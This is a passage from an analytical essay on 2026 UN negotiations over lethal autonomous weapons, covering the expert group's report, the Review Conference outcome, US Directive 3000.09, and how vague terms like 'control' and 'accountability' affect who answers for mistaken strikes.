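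Norway's reading works fairly well for air defence, where there may be no time for a new judgement. It would be hard to satisfy with a munition that searches farmland for 30 minutes. If the commander learnt after ten minutes that a refugee convoy had entered the search area, the law would require her to reconsider the attack, but without a recall signal she could not act on her decision.

### What changed by September 2026

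UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, lists a draft report of 7 July, a revision of 3 September and the final report. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair later told the committee preparing the November conference that the group had adopted the final report by consensus on 4 September. The debates show what delegations wanted to change in the chair's drafts, but not how the final text settled each point.

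By the last afternoon, the inverted wording, "control and human judgment", had prevailed throughout the text. A few hours before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that these references set no new legal standards and do not require constant direct control. According to the United Nations transcript, it also joined the consensus on the understanding that the elements create no new obligations.

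The definition of a lethal autonomous weapon changed too. The December text described a "functionally integrated" combination of weapons and technological components. In the adopted text, the components need only be "operating together". The chair considered the meaning much the same, and said the new phrase avoided terms that delegations might understand differently. EJIL: Talk! disputes that the meaning is the same. In a network of sensors, analytical software and launchers, one component may identify a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. It may then be impossible to say in advance which combination is the weapon. That would make it harder for a ministry to decide what to test, and for an inquiry to decide which engineers to question.

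On predictability, the December draft required only that the people using a weapon could adequately anticipate and control its effects. The July draft went further and required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, which the ICRC welcomed. In August the chair suggested removing the word "adequate" and extending predictability from the weapon's functions to its effects. On 2 September, Türkiye and France asked for "adequately" or a similar word, and China wanted to keep only reliability among the four terms. Russia said it did not know what the terms meant in practice. The chair conceded at the end of the morning that the paragraph needed more work.

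Pakistan gave the clearest defence of the four terms. According to the United Nations transcript, it argued that a commander can judge an attack beforehand only if the weapon is predictable, and that her judgement means something only if the weapon behaves consistently. It added that individual accountability and effective investigation afterwards require traceability and explainability. The argument about control is persuasive, but the one about accountability is too strong, because an inquiry can find that the ministry ignored its own test results without knowing why the network misread one lorry. The inquiry would still need the test records and the munition's settings, so traceability is harder to do without than explainability.

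States also disagreed about legal reviews, in which government lawyers check a weapon before an army uses it. Under the December draft, states "should" conduct them. The text before the group on the afternoon of 4 September had "must" instead, although Türkiye understood this to bind each state only as far as its existing obligations did. The chair's drafts also called for a new review after changes with a substantial impact on how a weapon selects and attacks targets. New Zealand pointed out that a state might need a review to determine whether the impact was substantial. For example, if the developer retrained the munition's software on pictures of farm lorries, nobody could tell from the change in the code alone whether the munition now missed more tanks or spared more civilians.

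Earlier versions restricted the weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, but this restriction was dropped before the July draft. The ICRC asked the group to restore it and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the July draft also lacked. Such rules would put fewer civilians at risk, but they would not settle who should answer for the remaining mistakes.

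Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) complains that the adopted report does not fully reflect the group's progress, but considers it a sufficient basis for negotiations. Many governments had already taken a similar view of the chair's drafts. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) records that 42 countries supported negotiating from those drafts in a joint statement of September 2025, and that more than 70 did a year later.

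### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the report. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. But the conference works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording weakened overnight. "Protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m., the text on the screen still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By 3:30, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

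On Saturday 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement left open whether future measures would be legally binding. So the conference created no new duty to keep control over a weapon, to investigate a mistaken strike or to compensate anyone. Existing law continues to apply, and what it requires is still disputed.

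Governments were able to agree because the word "instrument" can refer to a treaty or to a political declaration. It lets supporters of a treaty keep working towards one without committing opponents to one. The difference matters greatly to the families in the example strike, because breaching a treaty can give rise to a duty of reparation, while a state that ignores a declaration usually faces no more than embarrassment.

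### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has had its own rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, since 2012. The January 2023 version requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the American government ordered a revision.

The phrase concerns what a weapon's design permits, so a commander could have every opportunity for judgement and still sign the order without reading it. It also doesn't specify when the judgement takes place. The United States told the expert group in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, since no single level of judgement suits every situation, and that judgement over the use of force is different from manual control of a weapon. The munition in the example strike could therefore meet this requirement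 even if nobody was able to spare the lorry, because the commander exercised her judgement when she chose the target type, the box and the number of launches.

Other parts of the 2023 directive are more specific. Weapons must undergo realistic testing. They must complete their attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if they can't, they must stop or get further instructions from the operator. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them. These rules give people control at several points before a launch. The reviews also identify officials whom Congress could later ask why they approved a munition with a given error rate.

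The directive requires people who authorise or operate the weapons to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war. A superior could use this standard to judge the commander who launched without waiting for the reconnaissance aircraft. The directive uses "responsibilities" mainly in Hart's role sense, to mean the tasks of particular offices. Citing it therefore doesn't tell the families whether anyone failed at those tasks.

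### What vague wording achieves and what it costs

Negotiators have reasons for leaving words undefined. Ukraine's delegate told the group on 1 September that the absence of a definition can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should understand the consequences before adopting it. Norway argued the next day that the disputed terms gave enough guidance for future work, since nobody can settle every interpretation of a concept. Lawyers accept words like "reasonable" for the same reason. No treaty could list every box size, weather condition and type of road in advance, and a fixed rule about today's munitions might be useless for those of 2035.

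This defence is strongest for words that are vague about degree. One state may consider a weapon "adequately" reliable if it makes one wrong attack in 400 launches, while another may require no more than one in 4,000. Over 600 launches, the first rate gives 1.5 expected wrong attacks and the second gives 0.15. But the states agree on what they are measuring, and experience, shared test methods or later negotiations could bring them closer together.

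The defence is weaker for "accountability" and "control", because parties may agree on one of these words while accepting different duties. One government may think an internal army inquiry ensures accountability, while another expects a trial and a third expects compensation. Testing would not resolve this disagreement, since they have promised different things. Türkiye and a state that followed Norway's reading of the September text could both truthfully say that they support control and human judgment. Yet Türkiye's reading is compatible with a munition that nobody can recall, which the other state might refuse to buy.

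Domestic courts often settle such disagreements by interpreting a statute over many cases. The expert group has no court, and an international court might never hear a case about the example strike. Each state would then apply its own interpretation, and the attacking state's interpretation would usually determine what its soldiers did and what the victims learnt.

Vague wording can still be justified if it keeps talks going and states later make the duties precise. Some useful clauses would not need a definition of accountability. For instance, a treaty could require a state to investigate every attack in which an autonomous weapon hit something outside its intended class of targets, and to send the findings to the victims' government within a year. A separate clause could require payment whether or not the investigators found fault. Russia, which wanted to delete even the paragraph on internal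 investigations, would probably reject both.
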